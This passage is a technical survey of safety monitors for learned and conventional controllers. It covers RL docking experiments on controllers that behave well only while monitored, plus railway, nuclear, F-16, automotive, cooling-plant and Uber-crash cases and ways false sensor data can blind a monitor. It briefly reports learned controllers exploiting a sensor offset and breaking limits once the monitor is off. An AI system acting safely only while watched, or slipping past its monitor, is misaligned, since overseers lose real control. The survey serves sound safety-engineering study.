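A controller depends on its monitor if it behaves well only while the monitor is on. Hamilton and colleagues tested for this by training 880 controllers. They trained ten for each combination of task, learning algorithm, monitor and training method, because chance strongly affects what a controller learns. They had also tried to reproduce earlier studies with the original code. Some of those studies had given the safe learning methods an advantage, for example by letting only those methods start from easier positions. When Hamilton and colleagues corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

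The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two and three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 m from its target and had to come within 20 m at no more than 0.2 m/s. It also had to obey a speed limit that fell as it approached, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m.

Hamilton and colleagues compared two types of monitor on the docking tasks. One switches to a fallback, and the other, a control barrier filter, corrects the command as little as possible. Some versions of each type used a safe set calculated in advance, and others simulated the fallback during operation. The switching monitors tested the state that the proposed command would produce, so both types checked the command before it took effect.

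After training, each controller performed its task 100 times with the monitor on and 100 times with it off. The table shows the docking results for controllers that received a small penalty in training whenever the monitor intervened. These controllers learned with PPO, an algorithm that improves a controller using its most recent attempts.

| Task | Monitor during training | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Unsafe steps per run, monitor off |
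|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | Switching, precalculated set | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| 2D | Switching, simulated fallback | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| 2D | Filter, precalculated set | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| 2D | Filter, simulated fallback | 95% | 77% | 156 |
| 3D | Switching, precalculated set | 94% | 93% | 1.0 |
| 3D | Switching, simulated fallback | 89% | 92% | 1.2 |
| 3D | Filter, precalculated set | 89% | 89% | 6.0 |
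| 3D | Filter, simulated fallback | 3% | 0% | 78 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers "sometimes" become dependent on the safety bag, and that a switching monitor with a precalculated set is best for training. They attribute this advantage to the switching monitor waiting until the last moment to intervene, which lets the controller explore more and learn where the limits are. A filter corrects the controller earlier and more often. In two dimensions, with precalculated sets, the filter intervened on 199 steps per run and the switching monitor on about one.

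The evidence for switching in general is weaker than the evidence for that one version, since switching with a simulated fallback also produced dependent controllers in two dimensions. Some differences in docking success may be due to chance. For each type of monitor, Hamilton and colleagues also trained ten new controllers without any monitor, penalising them for breaking the speed limit. These groups were all trained the same way, but their success rates in two dimensions ranged from 68% to 93% with the monitor off, so the gap between 88% and 93% in the table means little. The gap between 1 and 153 unsafe steps is much harder to explain by chance, because all four groups trained without a monitor averaged about one unsafe step.

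For the two-dimensional task, an operator who always leaves the monitor on might still prefer a controller trained with a filter. These controllers docked slightly more often and took about 500 steps instead of 710. However, they offer little protection if the monitor fails, because they learned to rely on it to enforce the speed limit.

Filtering sharply reduced docking in one case. On the three-dimensional task, the filter with a simulated fallback intervened at every step. Docking fell from 80% of runs to 3% when this filter was added to controllers trained without a monitor.

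The penalty for interventions made a large difference. Without it, controllers trained with precalculated switching docked in 83% of runs with the monitor off, but they broke the speed limit on about two-thirds of their steps. Counting only successful dockings would not have revealed this. Penalising unsafe behaviour without any monitor was the most effective training method overall, but it requires a setting where breaking the limits does no harm, such as a simulation.

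Another training method recorded the monitor's replacement command as if the controller had chosen it, so the controller never learned that its own command was dangerous. Controllers trained this way with PPO almost never docked. On the pendulum, they needed 28 interventions in 200 steps and lasted an average of only 65 steps without the monitor. Phan and colleagues saw the same failure in their own pendulum simulation. Networks trained on replacement commands produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, usually after about 15 steps. Networks penalized for unrecoverable commands completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps.

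The choice of algorithm can change the result. SAC, Hamilton and colleagues' second algorithm, reuses older experience and explores more. It easily learned to balance the pendulum from corrected commands, while DDPG, an algorithm in the same family, failed in Phan and colleagues' version of the test. SAC rarely docked under any method, so its docking results are weak evidence about dependence. Hamilton and colleagues partly attribute these failures to a reward designed for PPO.

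*Learning When to Act* tested the effect of removing the monitor from controllers that also choose how long to wait between commands. Without the monitor, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 s on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 s on a cart balancing a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 s on a drone. The cart and the drone also strayed much further from their targets. The experiment removed both the interventions and the penalty for them at once, and Hamilton and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty could account for much of the difference.

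### Comparing the results

| Study | Plant | What the monitor tests | Source of danger | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesti and colleagues | Real pendulum and rover | Measured state | Push, wall, thrown box, altered commands | Recovery or collision in single runs |
| Phan and colleagues | Simulated rover, artificial pancreas and pendulum | State predicted from the command | The network's own mistakes | Runs that trigger the monitor |
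| Terrosi and colleagues | Simulated car | Measured distance and relative speed | The network's own mistakes in traffic | Coverage and crashes per km |
| Hamilton and colleagues | Simulated pendulum and spacecraft | Predicted state, or the command's effect on the safety margin | The controller's own mistakes | Success and unsafe steps with the monitor on and off |

The studies by Phan and by Hamilton agree most clearly that a controller depends less on its monitor if training penalises the behaviour that triggers an intervention, and that it can end up unable to work alone if the monitor silently replaces its commands during training. Terrosi and colleagues add that rarer interventions don't guarantee a safer system. All three sets of results support testing the controller and the monitor together, and repeating the tests after retraining.

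The studies by Phan and colleagues and by Terrosi and colleagues measure different things, though their results on further training seem to lead to opposite conclusions. Phan and colleagues count how often the monitor has to act, and in their simulations it always succeeds. On a real rover, some interventions would fail. Retraining cut the number of runs with interventions from 100 to 8, so the share that failed would have to rise more than twelvefold to cancel the benefit. In Terrosi and colleagues' study of a car, training from C2 to C5 reduced the network's crashes in default traffic from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre. But the share of crashes that the monitor missed rose by a factor of 1.79, more than the factor of 1.72 that was enough to cancel the gain.

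Nesti and colleagues' results can't be used in this calculation because the experimenters created the dangerous situations by hand. Pushing the pendulum tests whether the fallback can recover it, but doesn't measure how often the network would make a recovery necessary.

None of the four studies compares a monitor of the measured state with a command filter on the same plant. Hamilton and colleagues come closest, but even their switching monitor uses the proposed command. Most of the plants also change much faster than those for which Winther and Fredriksen recommend effect monitoring, so the wheeled rover and the car are demanding tests of whether a state monitor can act in time. They offer little evidence about how much freedom such a monitor would give a learned controller in a slow industrial process.

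## Systems in service

Railways, nuclear plants, fighter aircraft and cars have used independent monitors in daily operation for years, but those monitors watch people or conventional software. Published results from learned controllers on real physical systems are much rarer. The most detailed come from a program that Google and DeepMind tested on the cooling systems at two sites.

### The Elektra railway interlocking

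A railway interlocking controls signals and switches so that no two trains get conflicting routes. Alcatel Austria began developing Elektra, an electronic interlocking, in 1985. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) describes a system with two channels of different design and triplicated computers. The triplication keeps the railway running if one computer breaks down. The second channel is there for design faults, which triplication doesn't help against because three copies of a program all make the same mistake.

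One channel computes the interlocking's commands, and the other contains the safety bag. Nejdl and colleagues wrote the prototype's 100 to 200 safety assertions in OPS83, a programming language for rule-based AI. A rule for such a bag might allow a signal to turn green only if every track section on the route is empty and every switch on it is locked in the right position.

This example combines a command with the state of the railway, and an interlocking's bag has to check both. Turning a signal green is harmless if the route is clear but potentially fatal if another train is standing on it. The bag has to check the command before the signal changes. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs almost a kilometre to stop, so it may be too late to act once a wrong signal has affected the train's position. Elektra's bag is therefore best understood as an output monitor that uses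 the measured state. Some dangers arise without a new command, for example if a switch loses its lock after the signal has turned green, and the interlocking then has to respond to the state alone.

Elektra's bag supervised a controller that was conventional software. The first system went into operation in 1989, and Kantz and Koza report a total of about 15 by 1995. Even if all 15 had run for the full six years without a dangerous failure, they would have accumulated only about 790,000 hours of operation. By the formula for failure-free tests, this would support a rate below one dangerous failure in 260,000 hours at 95% confidence. The highest safety integrity level allows at most one in 100 million hours, so the case for Elektra's safety had to rest mainly on its design.

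Gerstinger, Kantz and Scherrer describe a later railway platform from Thales in Austria, launched in 2001 and used in more than twenty countries. In its most fault-tolerant version, three computers vote on every safety-critical decision. A cheaper version runs on one computer and requires a second, diverse version of the application. Gerstinger and his co-authors present these as ways to reach the same level of safety, but neither requires a bag with its own, smaller specification. The platform's wide use is therefore evidence for redundancy and diversity in general, but provides little evidence about safety bags in particular.

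### Control, limitation and shutdown in nuclear plants

A nuclear plant with the kind of limitation system that Bloomfield and Rushby describe has three layers that respond to the state of the reactor. If one of four coolant pumps fails at full power, the other three can't carry away as much heat, so the coolant gets hotter. The control system begins to lower the reactor's power, but it is built for small adjustments. The limitation system then inserts some of the control rods, which quickly cuts the power to a level that three pumps can handle. If the temperature still rises past a higher limit, the shutdown system inserts all the rods.

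The two outer layers use measurements such as temperature, pressure and neutron flux, which indicates the reactor's power. Neither needs the control system's commands as input, so both are effect monitors.

The shutdown system can also fail, and a software fault could disable all its redundant computers at once. According to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, plants often have a diverse actuation system as a backup for this case. Suppose the shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands and the backup once in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands. If a tenth of the shutdown system's failures have a cause that also disables the backup, the combined probability is

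(1/10,000) × (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/100) ≈ 1/92,000.

The shared cause makes a double failure about eleven times as likely, even though each system alone is as reliable as before. The IAEA reports that countries have different design criteria for these backups and haven't agreed on how much diversity is enough. The same question arises for a safety bag that shares a sensor or a computer with the system it guards.

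Human operators and conventional automation control these plants, so the plants' history provides no direct evidence about learned controllers. It also shows that layers of protection have limits. Bloomfield and Rushby count Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima among the accidents caused by unforeseen interactions in a complex system, sometimes combined with a component fault. In such accidents, components can meet their specifications and still contribute to a disaster.

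### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot afterwards. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have fainted from high acceleration, become disoriented, or fixated on a target.

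The system predicts collisions from navigation data, a digital terrain map and the aircraft's performance. At the last instant, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the acceleration of gravity. It is an effect monitor with prediction added, because it checks the aircraft's trajectory rather than the pilot's stick movements.

A simplified calculation shows why it needs more than an altitude limit. Suppose an aircraft is flying at a constant 200 m/s in a 30° dive, so that it loses 100 m of height per second. Rolling upright takes 1.5 s and costs 150 m. Gravity cancels about 1 g of the pull, and the remaining 4 g bends the flight path into a circle with a radius of

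200² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,020 m.

The aircraft loses another 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 m before it flies level. The recovery therefore has to begin at least 287 m above the ground, just under three seconds before impact. In a 60° dive at the same speed, it has to begin at about 770 m. A fixed limit of 770 m would interrupt much normal low flying, while a limit of 287 m would trigger the recovery far too late in the steeper dive.

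Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain why the designers made the system act so late. The designers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding the collision third. Earlier systems had only warned pilots. False alarms can undermine a pilot's trust in a warning, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to one. A system that takes over automatically solves the second problem, but a pilot who finds it annoying can switch it off.

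To find the earliest acceptable recovery, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold. They then rated their anxiety, which helped the researchers identify recoveries that had started sooner or later than the pilot intended. The nuisance budget is the time between the earliest acceptable recovery and the last one that would clear the ground. Its later end is the edge of the recoverable set. The switching boundary must fall inside the budget, along with allowances for delays and for errors in navigation and terrain data. For example, if pilots tolerate a recovery up to 1.5 s before the last possible moment, these allowances may total no more than 1.5 s.

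Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms mattered most for their trust. *Keeping the warfighter safe*, by Edwards Air Force Base, describes adjustments made since 2010 to the trajectory predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers to protect against more accidents and reduce unwanted activations.

#### Saves and unwanted activations

Counts of the aircraft and pilots saved differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent save in July 2020. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The most recent count is from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, which gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli branch repeated those figures in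 December 2026, with 13 pilots as a minimum, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

None of these counts comes with a figure for unwanted activations in service, so the record shows the benefit of acting late but not how well the designers met their second principle.

The counts also leave out failed recoveries. Even if the system had never failed when needed, 12 successes out of 12 would establish only that its success rate is at least 78%, at 95% confidence. Air Combat Command, which operates most of the US Air Force's fighters, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure on 103 test flights. By the same calculation, the chance of failure is below 0.18%, provided the tests were a fair sample of real emergencies. The often-quoted figure of 98% is the share of past ground collisions that the designers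 expected the system to prevent.

The saves are still strong evidence that the system is useful, because each one probably prevented a crash. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in the last two months of 2014, when the Air Force had just begun fitting the system. By 2016, the Air Force had fitted it to more than 600 F-16s. Kevin Price of the Air Force Research Laboratory now considers the problem "essentially solved" for the F-16 versions that first received the system.

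The F-16's ground collision avoidance system isn't fully independent, however. It uses data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it can't act if that computer fails, a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews in *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). It also relies on GPS and on the accuracy of the terrain map.

Human pilots were flying the aircraft in the recorded saves. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers. Those installations will add to the evidence from aircraft flown by humans. Learned control is only beginning to reach comparable aircraft. Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026) reports that six modified F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base are flying tests with autonomy software, which a human pilot on board can override.

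The designers' ranking of principles may also need to change for a learned controller. They put avoiding interference ahead of avoiding collisions partly because an irritated pilot might switch the system off. A network wouldn't switch it off out of irritation, so designers could let the monitor act earlier, giving up some low flying for a larger safety margin.

### Torque and acceleration monitoring in cars

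In most modern cars, the accelerator pedal has no mechanical link to the engine. A computer reads the pedal's position and sets the throttle and fuel injection, so a software fault could make the car accelerate by itself. German manufacturers developed a common design to guard against this, known as E-Gas, with three levels. The first level runs the engine. The second compares the torque the engine is producing with the torque the pedal position permits, and limits the engine's power if the difference is too large. The third uses a separate chip to test the computer by sending it test problems and checking the answers.

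The second level estimates the actual torque from measurements such as air flow or injected fuel, so it checks more than the raw command but not the car's movement. An acceleration monitor checks the movement by comparing measured acceleration with the maximum that the pedal position justifies.

Take a car with a mass of 1,500 kg, wheels with a radius of 0.3 m and a total gear ratio of 10. If the engine produces 100 Nm more torque than it should, the extra acceleration is

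100 × 10 / (0.3 × 1,500) ≈ 2.2 m/s².

With a heavy load and a trailer, a vehicle's total mass might be 3,000 kg and the extra acceleration from a torque fault only 1.1 m/s². An acceleration monitor that allows a deviation of 1.5 m/s² would miss the fault, but would detect it if the vehicle were light enough for the extra acceleration to exceed that limit. A torque monitor would measure the same 100 Nm in both cases.

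Slopes cause a similar problem. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity adds about 1 m/s² to the acceleration calculated from wheel speeds, even if the engine is idling. An accelerometer fixed along the length of the car avoids this error because it registers the effects of the engine, brakes and air resistance, but not the pull of gravity along the slope. Its reading can still be the same for a light car with a small torque error and a heavy car with a large one.

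The acceleration monitor is better when the engine no longer behaves as the torque calculation assumes. A worn diesel engine can suck in its own lubricating oil and burn it as fuel. The injectors then deliver very little, so a torque estimate based on injected fuel stays low while the car speeds up. The measured acceleration reveals the danger, but shutting off the injectors won't stop the engine. The monitor needs another way to stop it, such as a flap that closes the air intake, just as the tank with a stuck valve needs a second valve.

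The acceleration monitor is also slower, since it must filter out bumps and vibration. If it needs half a second to detect the fault in the lighter car, the car gains 1.1 m/s, or 4 km/h. That may be acceptable on an open road but not in a garage with a wall a metre ahead.

Conventional engine software follows rules and tables that engineers set, so the long use of torque monitoring is not direct evidence about learned controllers. Either type of monitor could also supervise a learned engine controller.

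### Learned control of cooling systems

Large buildings often use chilled water for cooling. A plant with several chillers, pumps and cooling towers produces the water, and fixed rules, called the Sequence of Operations, usually determine which machines run and at what settings. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) gave most of those decisions to a learned controller called BCOOLER. They worked with Trane, which provided the control equipment, to test it on a university campus and on a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

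BCOOLER makes a decision every five minutes:

1. It generates up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy 59 limits on its actions.
2. Ten neural networks predict each combination's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with the measured quantities to which another 24 limits apply, such as water temperatures.
3. It discards any combination that the networks expect to break one of those 24 limits.
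4. It usually chooses the remaining combination with the best energy prediction. In 5% of decisions it tries a promising but less certain one, in order to learn from the result.

For an upper limit L, a combination passes the third step if

μ + σ ≤ L,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ measures how much they differ. Suppose the water must not exceed 45°F. A combination with an average prediction of 44.2°F passes if σ is 0.5°F but fails if σ is 1°F. BCOOLER therefore keeps a larger margin where the networks disagree.

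The 59 action limits are a form of output monitoring, and BCOOLER can guarantee that it never recommends settings that break them. It can't guarantee that the plant will stay within the other 24 limits, because that depends on the weather, the building and the accuracy of the predictions. The third step is also not a safety bag, because the same ten networks predict both the energy savings and whether the plant stays within its limits. If all ten are wrong in the same way, they can predict that a harmful choice will save energy and stay within the limits.

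#### Handing control back to the rules

Outside the networks, protection comes from the building's control system and a set of handover rules. The control system checks every recommendation and can change it before it reaches the equipment. By default, the Sequence of Operations runs the plant, and BCOOLER can take over only after an operator flips a switch. Control returns automatically to the Sequence of Operations if BCOOLER exceeds a limit by more than a tolerated amount or finds no permitted combination. Google's team and Trane can also switch BCOOLER off by hand, after which Trane must flip the switch again before it can resume.

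The system hands control to the old rules when a measured quantity exceeds its limit by too much, which is effect monitoring of a learned controller on a real plant. The plant suits this method because water temperatures change slowly enough for the old rules to take over. But the limits mostly protect comfort and equipment, and Luo and colleagues allowed small violations of the 24 observation limits. To protect people from injury, the system would need to switch at a margin before the limit.

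The tests also support Winther and Fredriksen's argument that limits on commands restrict the AI. Several times, Luo and colleagues found that the old rules had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed it. At other times, the limits conflicted and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. The engineers and Trane then had to work out which limits were necessary. The facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but had never needed to write down every limit in advance.

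#### Savings and safety evidence

BCOOLER saved about 9% of the energy on the campus and 13% in the mixed-use building. At each site, it alternated daily with the Sequence of Operations for three months. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each change of controller and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. They had tuned the Sequence of Operations beforehand, so the savings over an ordinary plant might be larger. But the tests ran in the milder months between warm and cold seasons, and BCOOLER saved less when demand and temperatures were high, because the machines were already running near full capacity and it had fewer choices.

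Luo and colleagues' learned controller stayed within the 24 observation limits most of the time, about as often as the earlier rule-based controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. Luo and colleagues explain what triggers a handover to the fallback but don't say how many handovers occurred, so their results don't show how much the fallback contributed to the plant's acceptable behaviour.

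BCOOLER controlled two sites every other day for three months, which gives about 90 days of operation in total. Even if no dangerous event had occurred in that time, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that such events happen less than once every 30 days on average. This calculation also assumes that the controller stayed the same throughout, but Luo and colleagues retrained BCOOLER daily.

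A temperature sensor in one chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get 45°F in the main pipe, the maximum allowed. This saved energy, but if a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47°F until BCOOLER adapted. A monitor on the main pipe would detect the warmer water whatever BCOOLER had learned about the chiller, unless the main pipe's sensor was the one that had drifted.

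*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes this work as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting deployment. It doesn't count Google's earlier data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the controller might have used a predictive model instead. Luo and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, say the data centres used a similar core algorithm. Either way, the controller learned from data, so the distinction matters little for a safety bag.

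### How far a monitor's record carries over

A monitor that has worked well with people or conventional software may do worse with a learned controller, because it may face different dangers. In Terrosi and colleagues' simulations, training one network further was enough to lower the share of crashes the monitor prevented, and replacing a human pilot with a network is a much bigger change.

Suppose a collision-avoidance system prevents 99% of crashes from steady dives but only 80% of those from violent manoeuvres close to the ground. With human pilots, 95% of the emergencies are steady dives, often because the pilot is unconscious, so the system prevents about 98% of crashes overall. A learned controller can't lose consciousness, so steady dives may make up a smaller share of its emergencies. If half of its emergencies come from violent manoeuvres, the same system prevents only 89.5% of crashes,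 and the share of emergencies that end in a crash rises from about 2% to more than 10%. The learned controller could still be safer overall if it had far fewer emergencies, but the system's record with human pilots can't show whether it does.

The record is more useful for the parts of the system that stay the same. It can show that sensors survive years of vibration, that the switch to the fallback works, and that the fallback recovers the aircraft or plant from the states it has met. If someone counts the interruptions, it can also show how often the monitor interrupts normal operation. Bloomfield and Rushby compare guards for AI to the methods developed for off-the-shelf software and software of uncertain origin. Those methods also require evidence that the guard works, instead of evidence about the component behind it.

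To apply the service record to a learned controller, engineers need evidence for the situations that the old controller rarely caused. If they can prove that the monitor acts in time for every possible command, as in the timing condition, the service record can help confirm the proof's assumptions about the sensors, the actuators and the fallback. Otherwise, they have to collect new data with the learned controller running. Tests such as those at Eglin could supply some of this data if the Air Force recorded every approach to the switching boundary and the software version in use.

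## Hidden states and irreversible effects

A safety bag that monitors effects can work as designed and still fail to prevent an accident, because its measurements may not show the danger, or may show it only after the harm is permanent.

The monitor has only an estimate of the state from its sensors. A margin for gauge error or an interval observer can allow for errors in that estimate, but only up to a known limit. A margin can cover an error of a few centimetres in a pedestrian's position, but not a camera system's failure to detect her, because she is then missing from the estimate altogether.

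### Where a guard gets its picture of the world

Bloomfield and Rushby divide an AI-based system into perception and action. Perception builds a local model of the system's current surroundings, which for a car include the road layout, traffic signs and the positions of other road users. The action part combines the local model with a domain model, which describes how things behave, such as how far a car travels while braking.

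Engineers can usually write a domain model by hand and check the AI's actions against it with conventional software. The check is only as good as the local model it uses, so a guard with a fully verified calculation of braking distance may still let the car hit someone missing from that model.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore call a system "assuredly guarded" only if its guard is itself assured and uses no AI, for either perception or action. If the guard relies on AI, usually for perception, the system is "unassuredly guarded". They compare eight architectures:

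| No. | Architecture | Source of the guard's local model | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI perception and AI actions, no guard | – | No |
| 2 | As 1, with a conventional backup guard | The guard's own simple sensing | Yes, if the guard covers the hazards |
| 3 | As 1, with a conventional check on actions | The AI's perception | No |
| 4 | The action check from 3 and the backup guard from 2 | AI perception for the check, simple sensing for the backup | Yes, because of the backup |
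| 5 | As 3, but the action check has its own AI perception | A second, different AI | No |
| 6 | Two different AI perception systems build one local model for the controller and the check | Both AIs together | Weakly |
| 7 | As 6, with the backup guard from 2 | Both AIs for the check, simple sensing for the backup | Yes, because of the backup |
| 8 | As 7, with several backup guards for different conditions | As 7, with an assured detector to select the backup | Yes, because of the backups |

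Architectures 2 and 3 can contain the same safety calculation, but only the guard in architecture 2 has its own simple sensing, so an error in the AI's perception doesn't automatically disable that guard.

The action checks in architectures 4 and 7 are still useful because they reduce how often the backup has to intervene. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car whose main AI identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple backup would detect an unidentified obstruction and brake hard. A separate safety system, which treats every object as an obstruction with a protective zone around it, could have changed lanes earlier.

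Architecture 8 makes the backup less crude by adapting it to current conditions. In heavy traffic, the car might rely on forward radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, it might slow down and use cameras that look further ahead, without AI to interpret the images. The detector that recognises the conditions must also be assured, but Bloomfield and Rushby think its task is simple enough for this to be conceivable.

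A second AI perception system can help, but engineers can't easily establish how much. The benefit depends on whether the two systems fail independently, as it does with backup systems in nuclear plants. No feasible amount of testing can confirm that they do, and some situations are hard for any system to interpret. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise self-driving taxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such an event.

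### A guard that can measure the hazard

The unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a block of airspace is an example of architecture 2, because its navigation system doesn't have to recognise anything. Engineers can calculate the switching boundary from the aircraft's ability to turn.

Suppose the aircraft flies at 30 m/s straight towards the edge of the block, and the fallback turns it in a level 30° bank. Without wind, the radius of the turn is

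30² / (9.81 × tan 30°) ≈ 159 m.

If measuring, switching and rolling into the turn take up to two seconds, the aircraft covers up to another 60 m. With 10 m for navigation error, the monitor has to switch about 230 m before the edge. A tailwind increases this distance, so engineers would have to allow for the strongest wind.

The calculation doesn't depend on what the AI has recognised, so it remains valid if the AI mistakes a cloud for a mountain. But it covers only one hazard. Position alone doesn't show whether there is a second aircraft inside the block.

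Designers can sometimes change a system so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track instead of a road shared with cars and pedestrians, so that the guard doesn't need sophisticated perception. They also note that a "virtual cage", like the aircraft's block of airspace, can guard many robots.

### The 2018 Uber collision

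On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
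|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
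| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The first classification came from radar and the rest from lidar. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated objects classified as "other" as stationary and generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

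A simplified example shows why the lost history mattered. Suppose an object is 7 m to the left of the car's lane and, one second later, 5.6 m away. It is approaching at 1.4 m/s and will enter the lane in another four seconds. If the software discards the first position because the label has changed from "vehicle" to "bicycle", it can't calculate a speed from the one position that remains, so the object appears to be standing still at a safe distance.

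The car had enough room to stop. It was more than 100 m away when the system first detected the woman. It was travelling at about 20 m/s, and Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². With half a second to react, the car would have needed about 39 m to stop, a distance it covered in roughly two seconds at that speed.

A perfectly verified guard would still have failed if it had used the same predictions, as in architecture 3, because the woman's predicted path didn't cross the car's for most of the 5.6 seconds. A guard that only checked for objects already in the lane would also have acted too late, since she began to enter the car's path only 1.5 seconds before impact. To act in time, a guard would have had to track her movement regardless of how the software classified her. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

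#### Why the other safeguards failed

When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The delay was supposed to give the system time to verify the hazard or the human operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

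The car was then about 22 m from the point of impact, too close to stop by braking at 7 m/s². Braking immediately at that rate would still have reduced the impact speed to about 8 m/s, or 18 mph. But Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. When the delay ended, the system sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

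The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. She started steering 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only afterwards. Even if she had reacted perfectly, she had very little time left to act as a fallback.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, called City Safety, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

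After the crash, Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17, because braking gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. These results come from the manufacturer and assume ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walks in a straight line at constant speed, so they probably show City Safety at its best. They still suggest that an independent guard could have made a large difference. City Safety may not have been an assured guard in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense, since some driver assistance systems also use machine learning for perception.

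Uber's test fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times, but the company still hadn't corrected how its software handled changing classifications.

### Compromised controllers and false measurements

A state monitor can also protect a system from some cyberattacks. If an intruder takes over the learned controller, the actuators can still carry out only the commands in U. The timing condition already covers every command in U, so it doesn't matter whether a dangerous command comes from a badly trained network or an intruder.

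This protection works only if the rest of the safety system remains intact. Nesti and colleagues therefore used a hypervisor to isolate the sensing, the monitor and the fallback from the learned controller.

False measurements are a different problem. If the tank's gauge shows 2 m when the water is at 3.9 m, the monitor leaves the network in control, whether the gauge is broken or someone has altered its data.

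#### What a physical model can detect

Physics-based attack detection is a model check applied to the measurements. If y(k) is a measurement and ŷ(k) the value that the model predicts, the detector raises an alarm when

|y(k) − ŷ(k)| > τ.

The threshold τ has to allow for sensor noise and errors in the model. Suppose the resulting differences between predicted and measured values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the detector checks them independently once a second. A threshold of 3σ produces about 230 false alarms a day. Raising it to 5σ reduces this to about one every 20 days, but differences between 3σ and 5σ then no longer trigger an alarm.

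Some detectors add up small differences over time, which helps them find persistent errors. They need a tolerance, because small errors in the model would otherwise accumulate and set off an alarm. Unmeasured demand can also hide an error, as it can in any model check.

A detector of this kind can check only whether the measurements are plausible, so false data that agrees with the model passes. At best, engineers can calculate how large an error could remain hidden and add that amount to the safety margin. If the margin then takes up most of the tank, they need better sensors or a better model.

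An alarm also doesn't reveal the system's true state. This may not matter for the tank, because the fallback can close the valve without knowing the level. An aircraft has no equally simple safe action, and its fallback needs trustworthy measurements to keep the plane flying.

#### Independent sensors and cross-checks

A second gauge can expose errors that a model would miss. If both of the tank's gauges are accurate to within 5 cm, their readings can differ by at most 10 cm. A larger difference means that at least one is wrong. The monitor can then use the higher reading, so it won't miss a nearly full tank just because one gauge reads too low. But if one gauge reads too high, this can unnecessarily keep the network from having control.

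With three gauges, the monitor can use the middle reading. If at least two gauges are working properly, this reading is within 5 cm of the true level, however wrong the third is. The guarantee fails if the same fault or intrusion affects two gauges, so they should not all depend on one power supply or data network.

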